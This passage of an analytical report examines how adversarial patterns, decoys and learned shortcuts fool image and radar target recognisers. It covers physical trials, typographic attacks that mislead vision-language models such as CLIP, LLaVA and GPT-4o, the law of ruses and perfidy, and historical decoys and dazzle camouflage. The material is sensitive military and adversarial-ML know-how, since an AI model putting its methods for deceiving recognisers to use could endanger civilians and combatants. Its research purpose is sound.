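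The comparison patterns used the same colours in random arrangements. With one set of colours, the detector's average precision was 70% on people in random patterns and 26% on people in computed ones. With four other sets, it was 32 to 36 points lower on the computed patterns. The computed patterns also reduced other detectors' average precision by 18 to 51 points, though these detectors all belonged to one family of designs and had learned from the same public collection of photographs.

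The detector responded to a particular combination of colours and arrangement that nobody could have named in advance. Changing the colours of a computed arrangement cancelled nearly all of its effect, while random arrangements of the original colours left the detector working fairly well. This is clear evidence of a computed pattern, and it gives no reason to think that the detector had learned a shortcut such as "people don't wear green".

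*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also suggests a practical weakness in the camouflage, because changing a single colour in one of the patterns raised the detector's average precision by up to 17 points, and mud, fading and low sun all change colours. The paper leaves physical tests to future work, and its drawn people, who fill much of the picture, are very different from vehicles seen from a drone. When the researchers pasted the patterns onto people in ordinary photographs, instead of fitting them to the clothes, precision fell by only 2 to 7 points.

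### Radar and infrared

A patch of coloured ink may do nothing to a sensor that doesn't record colour. A thermal camera, for example, records the heat radiation from a surface, which depends mainly on the surface's temperature and material. To change how a vehicle looks to a thermal camera, its crew would have to insulate part of it, cool it, heat it, or cover it with a material that radiates heat differently.

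According to the Fraunhofer study, Zhu and colleagues made clothing in 2022 from aerogel, a light insulating material, in computed patterns that deceived thermal detectors even while the wearers were moving. A pattern of warm and cool areas would be harder to maintain on a tank than on a person, whose body stays at much the same temperature, because a tank warms up as it drives and cools when it stops, and the sun heats one side of it more than the other.

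The infrared results from the Dutch TNO study in the last section came from digital overlays on video. To reproduce the daytime pattern physically, a crew would have to keep many small areas of the vehicle at slightly different temperatures. The overlay was much less effective after dark, so the crew might need a different pattern at night.

An army can change a tank's heat signature more simply by parking it and letting it cool. If a recogniser relies on hot engines, this removes the cue. But a cold tank is also harder for a person to find in a thermal image, so the recogniser's failure to detect it would not be good evidence that it had learned a shortcut.

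An object's radar echo depends on its shape, its material and the direction of view. Zhang and colleagues, in RAND's feasibility study, point out that deceiving a radar recogniser in the field requires physically changing the object, for example with reflective surfaces. Building something that produces the desired pixels is much harder than editing them in a stored radar image, because each pixel combines the echoes from everything in a small area, and the echo from a metal edge or corner can change greatly when the radar moves. A cover that weakens or scatters the whole echo is simpler to make and requires no knowledge of the recogniser.

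The RAND study examines radar and radio signals as well as cameras. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of its experiments inserted the changes digitally and assumed full knowledge of the model, which is the attacker's best case. Success under those conditions shows that the model has a weakness, but not that an army could build something to exploit it. A failure would be more informative, since an attack that fails in the best case is unlikely to work in the field.

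The masking tests on MSTAR have the same limitation, since the researchers changed the ground in stored images and did not move a vehicle. However, an army could move a vehicle much more easily than it could physically reproduce most computed radar patterns.

### RAND's verdict on feasibility

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require extensive knowledge and often depend on access that an enemy wouldn't have, that cheaper and more practical methods are often more effective, and that combining sensors also reduces the risk. Hartnett and colleagues go further, describing the printed patches as "entirely ineffective" and concluding that such attacks are not a serious threat to overhead detectors with current methods.

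Later physical evidence on printed patches with computed patterns gives little reason to reject the more cautious verdict. Shrestha and colleagues' decals failed in all 21 photographs within the simulated range, Woo and Lee added no physical measurements, and the Fraunhofer camouflage exists only in simulation. The strongest evidence against the verdict is an older test in which Du and colleagues lowered a detector's confidence by two-thirds or more in one street. That result makes "entirely ineffective" too strong as a general conclusion, but they needed photographs of the street and complete knowledge of the detector.

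The outdoor trials used detectors that are now old, and newer ones might be more or less vulnerable. In the 2026 results, the more recent detectors in the Fraunhofer study lost much of their precision to computed patterns, whereas those in the simulated city lost very little. The difference may have more to do with size than with the detectors' age, because the Fraunhofer patterns covered most of a large figure in the picture, while the decals in the simulated city covered a small part of a distant vehicle.

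RAND's argument about attackers' knowledge is less convincing than its argument about physical difficulty. In RAND's test on small images, an attacker who knew neither the training data nor the design did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. The desert patches apparently failed because of their size in the drone's footage, not a lack of knowledge, since the researchers had all four detectors.

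The claim that simpler methods often work better has gained support since 2022. Random roof patches caused most of the loss of precision in Woo and Lee's digital tests, and a grey square achieved much of the effect of a computed decal. An army that learned this would have little reason to compute a pattern. The results should also worry the detector's owner, because a detector that loses more than half its precision to a random pattern on the roof is unreliable whether or not anyone designed the pattern.

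The verdict also covers only adversarial attacks, which Zhang and colleagues define as AI-based techniques for fooling a classifier. It doesn't apply to a navy that guesses that a model relies on grey hulls and repaints its ships. The difficulties that defeated the printed patches matter less for repainting, because a hull that is blue all over is still blue from a long way off and from most angles, and no printer has to reproduce a fine pattern. It could therefore be easier to exploit a shortcut based on a large, plain cue than to make a computed pattern work on a physical target, even though computed patterns do more damage in digital tests. None of these trials tested this by changing a cue that the researchers had first shown the detector to rely on.

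In RAND's imagined scenario, the AI system processes far more data than people could search themselves, so they review only the targets it reports. They might catch a false alarm this way, but they would never see a target that camouflage had hidden from the system. This is a reason for caution even if camouflage rarely succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND considered only attempts to hide a target, leaving out decoys because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Yet their patches were better at creating false alarms than at hiding vehicles. When they pasted the larger patch into drone images, the detector still found almost as many real vehicles as before, but it reported so many false ones that its average precision was close to zero.

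## Experiments in which a false object carries the cue

A decoy meant only for a model may need nothing but the cue, whereas one meant for a human observer has to look like a tank, with tracks, a turret and a gun of about the right size. RAND left decoys out, but other researchers have tested several kinds of false objects on civilian models.

### Images that people can't recognise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence but that people could not recognise. They used AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their program repeatedly picked an image, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. If the altered image scored higher for some class than any earlier image had, the program kept it as the new best image for that class.

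When the program altered individual pixels, it usually failed. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across all 1,000 classes was about 22%, although for 45 classes the program found an image that scored at least 99%. It did much better building images from regular shapes and repeated patterns, reaching a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

Many of these patterned images contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, which is not part of a starfish. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the program only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features its members normally have. Some images also scored at least 99.99% on a second network,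 while others worked only on the network they were made for.

AlexNet's confidence scores divide 100% among its 1,000 classes, none of which is "nothing", so a score of 99% for "baseball" means only that it fitted far better than the other 999. A target recogniser can normally report that no target is present. The researchers tried adding a class for false images and retraining with it. On a smaller network that reads handwritten digits, the program kept finding new images that worked, even after many rounds of retraining. But the program could test an unlimited number of images on the network, which an enemy usually can't do.

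Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied how much of an image can change while the network's answer stays the same. Let D(x) be the network's label for image x, and o(x) the label a person would give it. They looked for pairs of images with

D(x*) = D(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

The researchers built a network that can also run backwards. It turns an image into a long list of numbers, of which 1,000 are the class scores and the rest play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. This image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. An approximate version of the method also worked on an ordinary network.

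An army probably couldn't build objects that reproduce such images, because the result depends on exact pixel values. But the experiment shows that class scores can depend on very little of what a person sees. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. If a tank recogniser can already sort its training images by the ground, learning about guns may barely reduce its loss.

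Training a network to resist small computed changes can make this problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter what the image shows.

### Photographs that contain only the accompanying object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used real photographs, which are much better evidence than computed images that an ordinary object can cause a false alarm. About 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird". The networks also labelled graffiti as a freight car and eucalyptus leaves as a koala.

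To find such cues, the researchers split one network's evidence for each class into components and generated an image that maximised each component. A person then looked at ten components per class and marked those whose images showed mainly something other than the class. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 cues in 233 classes.

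Most of the hummingbird images had no feeder in them, so the networks had presumably learned to recognise the bird as well. Removing the feeder would then cause few misses, even though the feeder alone can cause a false alarm. A cue can therefore be very useful for decoys even if it is useless for camouflage. The limit on misses in the theory section came from test targets that lack the cue. A similar limit on false alarms would have to come from test images that contain the cue without the target, and the test set may have none. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that developers can't detect this kind of error by monitoring test scores.

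For 100 of the cues, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that showed the cue but not the object. They used AUC, the measure from the chest X-ray study, to assess how well each network's scores separated these from photographs of the real object. ConvNeXt-L, a larger relative of the network in Shaya's masking tests, had an average AUC of 0.803, so a photograph of the cue alone outscored one of the real object about one time in five. Another network, ViT-B, had a higher AUC of 0.850 but was less accurate on ordinary test images (81.1%, against 84.8%), so choosing between the two by test accuracy would have favored the one that was easier to deceive in this way.

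ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include bird feeders, so any label for an empty feeder would have been wrong. The missing class can't explain every error, because some photographs showed bees sitting on the feeder and the networks still labeled the image "hummingbird", although "bee" was one of their classes. A version of ConvNeXt-L first trained on a larger collection that does have a bird feeder class improved to 0.910 but still made mistakes.

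None of these figures measures how often a network would mistake an ordinary photograph of a feeder for a bird, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of their four networks had already misclassified. The models are also several years old. Newer ones may rely less on such cues, but the 2026 chest X-ray study in the opening section found a similar weakness in current medical models.

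### Written labels

A single written word can mislead a model trained on both images and text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model of this kind, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One unit in CLIP responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". According to OpenAI, this could be used to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, and photographs of handwritten text often worked too. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because it had a note reading "iPod" on it. The word probably works as a shortcut because a photograph that contains the word "pizza", for example, often does show pizza.

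*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on newer models. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The model had to choose between the object's name and the handwritten word. The researchers also made a second set of the same photographs in which they covered the writing with the colour of the note, so the difference between the two scores comes from the word and not from the note itself.

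| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the version used in LLaVA) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so this version of CLIP chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points. The LLaVA models process images with the same version of CLIP and share its weakness, but the one with the largest language model did much better than the others. Size doesn't always help, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. By 2025, the weakness was much smaller in the best models but had not disappeared. Their developers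 have since released newer models.

These results apply to target recognition only if the recogniser is built on a model that has learned to associate written words with objects. A detector trained only on labelled vehicles has no basis for connecting the word "tank" with tanks. The notes were also close to the camera. To fool a drone far overhead, the letters might have to be several metres high, and any human observer would see them too. The written word was also always one of the two permitted answers, which made the deception easier.

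### Phantom road signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, and found that both could treat a flat image shown very briefly, called a phantom, as a real object. In one test, they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. An earlier version of the work, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), reports that phantoms could cause a car to steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

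A picture of a stop sign differs from an empty bird feeder because it has the shape, colour and lettering of a real sign. It lacks depth and a sensible location. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, but strong evidence that a false object can make a commercial product act, which none of the other experiments in this section tested. The earlier version describes a model that detected the phantoms with an AUC of 0.99 by examining each object's context, surface and reflected light, so the information needed to reject them was available.

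### What a battlefield decoy would need

None of these experiments used a military recogniser. Rosenzweig and colleagues' experiment with rubbish bins is probably the closest to a battlefield case, because their closed model could output "no car". The candidate shortcuts only doubled its false alarms, a much smaller effect than one might expect from the bird feeders. A recogniser trained on many images of empty ground and farm vehicles might be even harder to fool.

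A decoy that has only the cue is also easy for a person to reject. An analyst who checks every report can dismiss a patch of churned mud with no vehicle on it in a few seconds, while a good inflatable tank might draw a missile. The cue alone is most useful against a weapon that selects its own targets, or where analysts have too many reports to check. Against a model backed by a careful analyst, an army would do better to put the cue on a realistic dummy.

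A field trial would have to separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the dummy. Researchers could set out a realistic dummy without the cue, the same dummy with the cue, the cue alone, and an equally odd object without the cue, then count how often the recogniser classifies each as a target. If it classified only the realistic dummies as targets, with or without the cue, its false alarms would not be evidence of a shortcut.

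### Civilian objects that carry the cue

If a recogniser relies on churned mud, farmers will cause false alarms by working their fields. The drone in the theory section reported 0.18% of ordinary objects as targets, but that rate is also an average. If 10 of the 1,000 ordinary objects were tractors, and the model reported each of them 15% of the time, tractors would cause 1.5 of the 1.8 expected false alarms. Each tractor would be about 500 times as likely as any other ordinary object to be reported, so the low overall rate would greatly understate the risk to tractor drivers.

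An opponent can also deliberately put a cue on civilian objects. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, imagines such a case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). A vendor at a market in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines, and the occupying army's automatic sentry guns mistake them for rifles and kill dozens of villagers. The enemy planned this to discredit the occupiers, who then withdraw the guns.

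The story is fictional, but in 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle with a computed pattern, and Google's image classifier labelled it "rifle" with about 90% confidence, even when they turned it around, as Kwik (2024) recounts in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*. A shortcut could put civilians in danger without any action by an enemy. If sentry guns had learned to associate rifles with long coats, anyone in a long coat would be at risk.

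### Ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict generally allows armies to deceive each other. Kwik explains that most countermeasures, including false signals and camouflage, count as ruses of war, which are lawful as long as they break no other rule. On this reading, an army may set out a dummy tank in an empty field. An enemy that fires at it is the attacker and has to take precautions to protect civilians.

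The law prohibits perfidy, which means getting an enemy to hold fire by pretending to have protected status, for instance as a civilian or a Red Cross worker. A dummy tank is unlikely to be perfidious because it invites fire, but camouflage is more likely to raise the question of perfidy. In one of Kwik's examples, soldiers wear sunglasses that make the enemy's model label them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, although no person has seen a red cross or been deceived by one.

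Kwik prefers to read the rule against perfidy as protecting only human adversaries from deception, because a machine just executes its programming. He accepts that the case for perfidy is stronger if the label causes a human operator to cancel a strike. The soldiers also may not know which label they are triggering, since they can see only that the weapon doesn't fire. Someone who disagrees with Kwik could argue that the model acts on behalf of its user, so deceiving the model deceives the user.

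Under Kwik's preferred reading, using the same sunglasses could be perfidious when an operator checks the weapon's targets and lawful when nobody does. But in both cases the enemy may respond by giving less weight to the Red Cross label, which would endanger real medical staff. The rule's purpose therefore seems to favour the broader reading, at least when the soldiers know which label they are producing.

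A decoy can also imitate civilians. An army might make the enemy's model falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the enemy cancels a strike to avoid killing them. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger, but he thinks there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

### When planting a cue is itself an attack

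When a false alarm harms civilians, Kwik decides which side attacked them by looking at what the person who planted the cue intended and could foresee. If they wanted the weapon to fire on civilians, as in the turtle story, they have attacked civilians and may have committed a war crime. If they only wanted the weapon to waste ammunition and didn't care what it hit, he would still treat this as an attack when they could foresee injury or damage. They would then have to estimate the likely harm to civilians, take precautions, and give up the plan if the harm would be excessive.

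Other legal authorities require more before they treat a defender as an attacker. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of parts of the law of armed conflict, covers people who hack an enemy's weapon. By Kwik's account, it holds them responsible as attackers if they intend the weapon to fire indiscriminately, but not if they only foresee it. William Boothby, another legal scholar, calls redirecting an attack away from its target a "parry" and doesn't think it makes the defender an attacker.

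Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual because people often can't see a computed pattern, so even a careful user may be unable to detect the deception in time. This reason is weaker for shortcuts, because anyone can see churned mud and the developers could have tested whether their model relied on it. Kwik also says that users must check their systems for deceptions they can foresee and identify. The owner of a weapon that relies on a cue people can name may therefore bear more responsibility than the owner of one deceived by a hidden pattern. If the shortcut was undiscovered, the owner's responsibility would depend largely on whether they should have found it.

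Neither side's failures excuse the other's. In Kwik's analysis, the weapon's owner must still protect civilians even if the enemy has broken the law by planting a cue. Even when planting a cue isn't an attack, an army may not do it if the weapon will obviously open fire in a crowded street. A decoy that is lawful in an empty field could therefore be unlawful beside a market.

Kwik writes that no binding law deals specifically with deceptions aimed at AI, and the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes a research project on the questions he raised. The article mentions the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare already causes missiles to miss their targets. Kwik also concedes that investigators may struggle to prove what the person who planted a cue knew. Probably only the weapon's owner has the records needed to work out why it fired, and the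 owner has an interest in blaming the enemy.

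## The historical record of decoys and camouflage

Armed forces were working out which cues their enemies relied on long before anyone trained a model to find tanks. In some cases, we know what the cue was, how the other side exploited it and how the enemy responded. These cases involved human observers or weapons that followed rules chosen by engineers, not learned models. Good measurements are rare, and many reports of success come from the deceivers themselves.

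### Torpedoes that steered by propeller noise

In September 1943, German submarines in the Atlantic began using the T5, a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers and was meant mainly for convoy escorts. The British countered with Foxer, a set of metal pipes that a ship towed well astern. The pipes banged together and made more noise than the propellers, so a torpedo that followed the loudest noise would head for them.

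Foxer, a noisemaker towed behind Allied escorts, imitated only the ship noise that German acoustic torpedoes homed on, and it looked nothing like a ship. Its noise also interfered with the escort's own sonar. The Germans designed a later torpedo, the T11, to be less easily diverted by such decoys, but it came too late to have much effect.

It is hard to say how many ships Foxer saved, because escorts also changed speed and course to avoid the T5 torpedo, and German claims of sinkings are unreliable. After the first convoy battle in which they used the T5, submarine crews claimed to have sunk twelve escorts, but they had sunk three. The crews usually dived after firing so that the torpedo would not turn on their own boat, and they mistook distant explosions for hits. Foxer did not cause this mistake, but the mistake shows how badly a weapon's users can misjudge its results when they can't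 see what it hits.

### Flares and the missiles designed to ignore them

Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards the strongest infrared source in view, which was normally the target's engine. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* explains that a flare burns hotter than an engine, so an aircraft could break the missile's lock by releasing one. Engineers then designed missiles to use other cues to tell the two apart. A flare brightens in a distinctive pattern, sits above or below the aircraft, and slows down quickly after release. Flares and engines also give off different proportions of infrared in different bands, so a missile that senses two bands can compare them. Flare makers then developed flares that have their own thrust, or whose infrared output is closer to an engine's.

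In one episode from this contest, a missile failed much as a model does when its test set is misleading. John Manclark commanded the secret American squadron that flew Soviet fighters in the mid-1980s. By his account, which *Aviation Week* reported in 2012, the squadron obtained a flare dispenser from a Soviet aircraft shot down in Afghanistan and used it to test the AIM-9P, an American missile designed to reject flares. The missile rejected American flares but steered toward the Soviet ones. Manclark said its designers had worked with American flares, while the Soviet ones were dirty and inconsistent and differed in burn time, brightness and how they separated from the aircraft.

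If this is right, the designers tested the missile only against flares with the American characteristics, much as a navy might test its ship recogniser only on grey warships. Even a perfect score in those tests could not show how often the missile would fail against other flares. The Soviet Union would not have needed to know anything about the missile for its flares to work, and nothing in Manclark's account suggests that it designed them to exploit the weakness.

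The evidence for Manclark's story is his own recollection, about 25 years later, with no hit rates. FTD (1974), a declassified report for the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, provides some evidence that the US Air Force ran tests of this kind. It covers airborne tests of standard American flares against American Falcon missiles and Soviet Atoll missiles. Because the flares were American, these tests can't confirm how an American missile performed against Soviet flares. Some people suspect the same weakness in the AIM-9X, a newer missile in the same family that failed to track a Syrian Su-22 in 2017, but this is only a theory. Manclark's story is plausible and worth retelling as his account, but it is not an established result.

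Even if every detail is true, a missile of that period differs importantly from a trained model because engineers wrote its rule for rejecting flares. When the rule failed, they could look up which properties it used, whereas the developers of a neural network have no written rule to consult.

### Decoy fires, dummy launchers and dummy tanks

German bomber crews attacking British cities at night in 1940 and 1941 often aimed at fires that earlier aircraft had started. The British therefore built decoy sites in open country and lit large fires there once a raid had begun, while firemen tried to put out the real ones. They also set up false runway lights to attract bombers at night and dummy aircraft to attract them during the day.

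According to British records, these sites drew several hundred attacks. But some of the bombs may have landed near a decoy by chance, since night bombers often missed their targets by miles. The daytime dummies had to be more convincing, because German analysts could study photographs of a false airfield for as long as they liked, whereas a bomber crew had a few minutes in the dark.

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted for the lorries that Iraq used to launch Scud missiles. Crews looked for the launcher's shape and its infrared and radar signatures. They reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, an official American study published in 1993, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most of the objects they hit were probably decoys, tanker lorries or other things with similar signatures. People could not tell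 some of the decoys from real launchers at 25 yards.

The drivers of the tanker lorries came under attack because their vehicles happened to look like launchers. The Survey doesn't show how many of the 80 claims were due to deliberate decoys. Decoys alone can't explain why the real launchers survived, because the Iraqis also hid them and drove them away soon after firing. American crews saw 42 launches from the air but located the launcher well enough to attack in only eight cases.

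NATO's claims from the 1999 war over Kosovo also shrank. It first said it had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks, and later reduced this to 93. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that American investigators on the ground had found 14 wrecks. Dummy tanks were one reason for the difference, but pilots may also have counted the same tank twice, and the Serbs could have removed some of the wrecks. The difference is therefore at best an upper limit on what the dummies achieved.

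In a paper for Finabel, a European army organisation, Robitaille (2025) recounts that the Serbs placed some decoys, including inflatable bridges, where there were no roads. A photograph analyst who sees a bridge with no road leading to it has good reason to doubt that the bridge is real. A model that had learned only what bridges look like from above could not use the missing road to identify the decoy. A model that relied heavily on roads might reject the decoy, but it might also mistake a bare strip of road for a bridge.

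Decoys and camouflage have also been tested under more controlled conditions. Robitaille quotes a US Army manual that mentions several American studies from the 1980s and 1990s, in which camouflage and concealment greatly reduced correct attacks on targets, especially when combined with decoys. The quotation gives no figures. The Chinese army claims that decoys can increase the survival of its forces by up to 40%, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

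### Dazzle and the figures from 1918

A submarine commander in the First World War had to aim his torpedo at where a ship would be when the torpedo arrived. He had to estimate the ship's speed and direction, largely from how it looked. In 1917, the British began painting ships in large, sharply contrasting shapes designed by the marine artist Norman Wilkinson. *The Dazzling Zoologist* (Murphy and Bellamy, 2009) puts the total at about 4,000 merchant ships and 400 naval vessels.

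This "dazzle" painting was meant to mislead the commander about where a ship was going. He would still know that it was a ship, so the error was neither a miss nor a false alarm in the sense used for target recognisers. Dazzle is therefore a poor precedent for the striped Russian trucks of 2026, whose paint is supposed to stop a model recognising a truck.

In April 1918, the First Sea Lord wrote that it was hardly possible to tell whether dazzle painting worked, according to archive papers summarised in Warshipsresearch's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026). A small committee, including the Admiralty's Director of Statistics, was to examine the results month by month and say whether they justified the time and labour. It finished its report on 31 July.

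Modern accounts repeat a set of percentages from the Admiralty's analysis that year. They usually cite two histories, Guy Hartcup's *Camouflage* (1979) and a 2009 book by Peter Forbes.

| | Dazzle ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which submarines attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Ships that sank, of those torpedoed | 43% | 54% |
| Ships struck amidships, of those torpedoed | 41% | 52% |
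| Ships of more than 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

Fast Company (2026) gives the first three rows and takes them as a hint that commanders had trouble aiming. It leaves out the last and most important row, which shows that the dazzle ships were much larger on average. A large ship is a more valuable target and easier to see, so submarines might attack it more often whatever its paint. It can also survive damage that would sink a small one.

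Differences in size could account for the first two rows completely. Suppose submarines attacked large ships on 2.34% of sailings and smaller ones on 0.94%, regardless of paint. If ships of both sizes sailed equally often, the attack rate for the dazzle ships would be

0.38 × 2.34% + 0.62 × 0.94% ≈ 1.47%

The same calculation with 13% and 87% gives 1.12% for the unpainted ships. Suppose also that attacks on large and smaller ships were equally likely to hit, and that 30% of large ships sank after a hit, compared with 63% of smaller ones. Then 43% of the torpedoed dazzle ships and 54% of the unpainted ones would sink, as in the table, even though the paint has no effect in this example. I chose these rates to fit the table, and nobody knows the true ones, but they aren't absurd.

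Size might also explain the third row. A torpedo that would pass just ahead of a short ship may hit the bow of a long one, so longer ships could be hit more often near the ends even if the commanders aimed equally well.

The table omits the most useful number, the share of attacks that ended in a hit. If dazzle spoiled the commanders' aim, that share should have been lower for dazzle ships. If it was the same for both groups, dazzle ships sank slightly more often per sailing (1.47 × 0.43 = 0.63, compared with 1.12 × 0.54 = 0.60 for the other ships).

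Wartime shipping figures don't settle the question either. According to *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024), submarines sank, damaged or captured 3,725 Allied ships in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. Both dazzle and convoys spread during that time, and historians usually credit the convoys for the decline. Between March and November 1918, 78 unpainted American merchant ships of at least 2,500 tons were lost, against 18 painted ones. This comparison means little unless we know how many unpainted ships there were, though Fast Company calls it a cleaner signal.

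The Admiralty found "no definitive case on material grounds" for any benefit, according to Raven's *The Development of Naval Camouflage 1914*. But it thought the painting might continue on a smaller scale, because it was cheap and had raised the crews' confidence. Murphy and Bellamy, citing the committee's report in the British National Archives, also say that the committee found little effect on the rate of attack but an important effect on morale. The US Navy examined the same method and considered its value "beyond doubt", at least for large, fast ships.

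### Witnesses to dazzle

Much of the praise for dazzle came from the side that used it. A 1919 newspaper article, *WHAT "DAZZLE" DID*, reports a lecture in which Wilkinson presented testimony from Royal Navy officers who had been asked to describe the painted ships. One had mistaken an oil tanker for a tug towing a barge. Wilkinson also submitted the merchant captains' opinions appended to the committee's report, according to Warshipsresearch's *Statement from the first officer of HMS Primrose about dazzle painting* (2026).

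In a well-known tribute, a German submarine captain supposedly called one ship's camouflage the best he had ever seen. Raven prints the same words among reports from British ships, so the witness may not have been German.

People who believed in dazzle could find support for it in almost any result. In a talk from April 1918, which the Naval History and Heritage Command has published, a British officer said submarines had sunk 28 ships in the past week and had attacked another 19 without success. He thought the 19 failures showed that something was worrying the enemy, though he admitted it might not be the paint. It is impossible to tell whether 19 failures was unusual without knowing how often attacks on unpainted ships failed.

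In their notes to *Lieutenant Norman Wilkinson, to Rear Admiral Clement Greatorex, Director of Naval Equipment*, US Navy historians call the effectiveness of dazzle camouflage "highly suspect". They cite one authority's view that it never fooled a German submarine, because a ship can't hide its wake. That view is also too strong for the evidence, since nobody could know what every submarine commander thought he saw.

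### Measuring the illusion

Experiments can at least test whether the paint changes what people see. Lovell and colleagues asked 16 people to judge the direction of a computer model of the liner *Mauretania*, as it would look from 750 metres away. The model was painted plain grey or in one of five patterns. A regular pattern of circles, drawn to make the ship's side seem to slant away, shifted the perceived direction by about 10 degrees. A simplified version of Wilkinson's design for the ship shifted it by about 9 degrees, while an older pattern of light and dark blotches hardly shifted it.

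A second, larger effect, the horizon effect, occurred even with plain grey ships. People tended to see a ship travelling within about 30 degrees of parallel to the horizon as exactly parallel to it. Fast Company mistakenly says dazzle's stripes work through this effect. According to the discussion in *Dazzle camouflage*, the horizon effect typically cancelled the benefit of the pattern. The horizon effect was weaker in people with more sailing experience, so the paint may have worked best on the most experienced observers.

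These errors are far smaller than those in the British officers' reports. Raven quotes one officer who could not judge a ship's course to within 12 compass points, or 135 degrees. Lovell and colleagues excluded 93 of their 2,802 trials for errors of more than 90 degrees, usually caused by mistaking the bow for the stern, but this mistake was not significantly more common with any one pattern. The officers often saw their ships from several miles away, which might account for some of the difference in error size.

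In 1919, Leo Blodgett reported that dazzle could shift the perceived direction of model ships by up to about 60 degrees, which seemed to support the larger errors. In *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, Meese and Strong (2025) found problems with his analysis and control experiment. After correcting for these problems, they attributed only about 7 degrees to the paint and 19 to 23 degrees to the horizon effect. Similarly, much of the apparent success of the computed patches in the physical trials disappeared when researchers compared them with ordinary patches.

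The effect of a 10-degree error in judging a ship's direction depends on the ship's angle to the commander's line of sight. A ship making 10 knots covers about 310 metres during a torpedo's one-minute run. If it is crossing his view at right angles, the error shifts his aim sideways by only about 5 metres. If it is travelling at 45 degrees to his line of sight, the error can shift his aim by 41 metres. A 100-metre ship looks about 71 metres wide at that angle, so a torpedo aimed at the middle would just miss. The shift would be smaller for a slower ship, and Lovell and colleagues also conclude that dazzle camouflage could have helped only ships that were fast enough.

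### Magruder's principle and trained models

Magruder's principle, often cited by students of military deception, holds that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to create a new one. *Deception Maxims*, a 1981 study for the CIA, named it after the Confederate general John Magruder, who in 1862 marched a small force around near Yorktown to make it look large. The opposing Union commander was already inclined to overestimate his enemies. The Allies had a similar advantage before the Normandy landings, since many German commanders already expected the invasion near Calais. Robitaille credits inflatable tanks with a significant part in the deception's success, but double agents and false radio traffic were probably more important.

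The principle carries over fairly well to learned shortcuts. Whatever appeared with the targets in a model's training images affects its output in a similar way to how beliefs about the enemy's plans affect a person's judgment. A decoy can exploit such a cue by reproducing it, without any change to the model. The decoy's position can also matter, as the position of the misleading patches did in the street-scene experiment by Rosenzweig and colleagues.

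The principle carries over less well in other respects. A commander's expectations build up over months, and he may explain away reports that contradict them. A detector that scores each image separately isn't affected by what it reported yesterday, so a long campaign of false signals would achieve nothing against the detector itself. Computed patterns don't fit the principle either, because they can cause an error without looking like anything a person would expect to see with the target.

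A deception may have to fool both the model and the people who use it. A dummy tank with the cue the model relies on could make it report a target, but a commander is more likely to believe the report if the dummy stands where he already expects tanks. The Serbian decoy bridges that had no roads leading to them might have fooled a model and still failed to convince a commander.

### Whaley's types of deception

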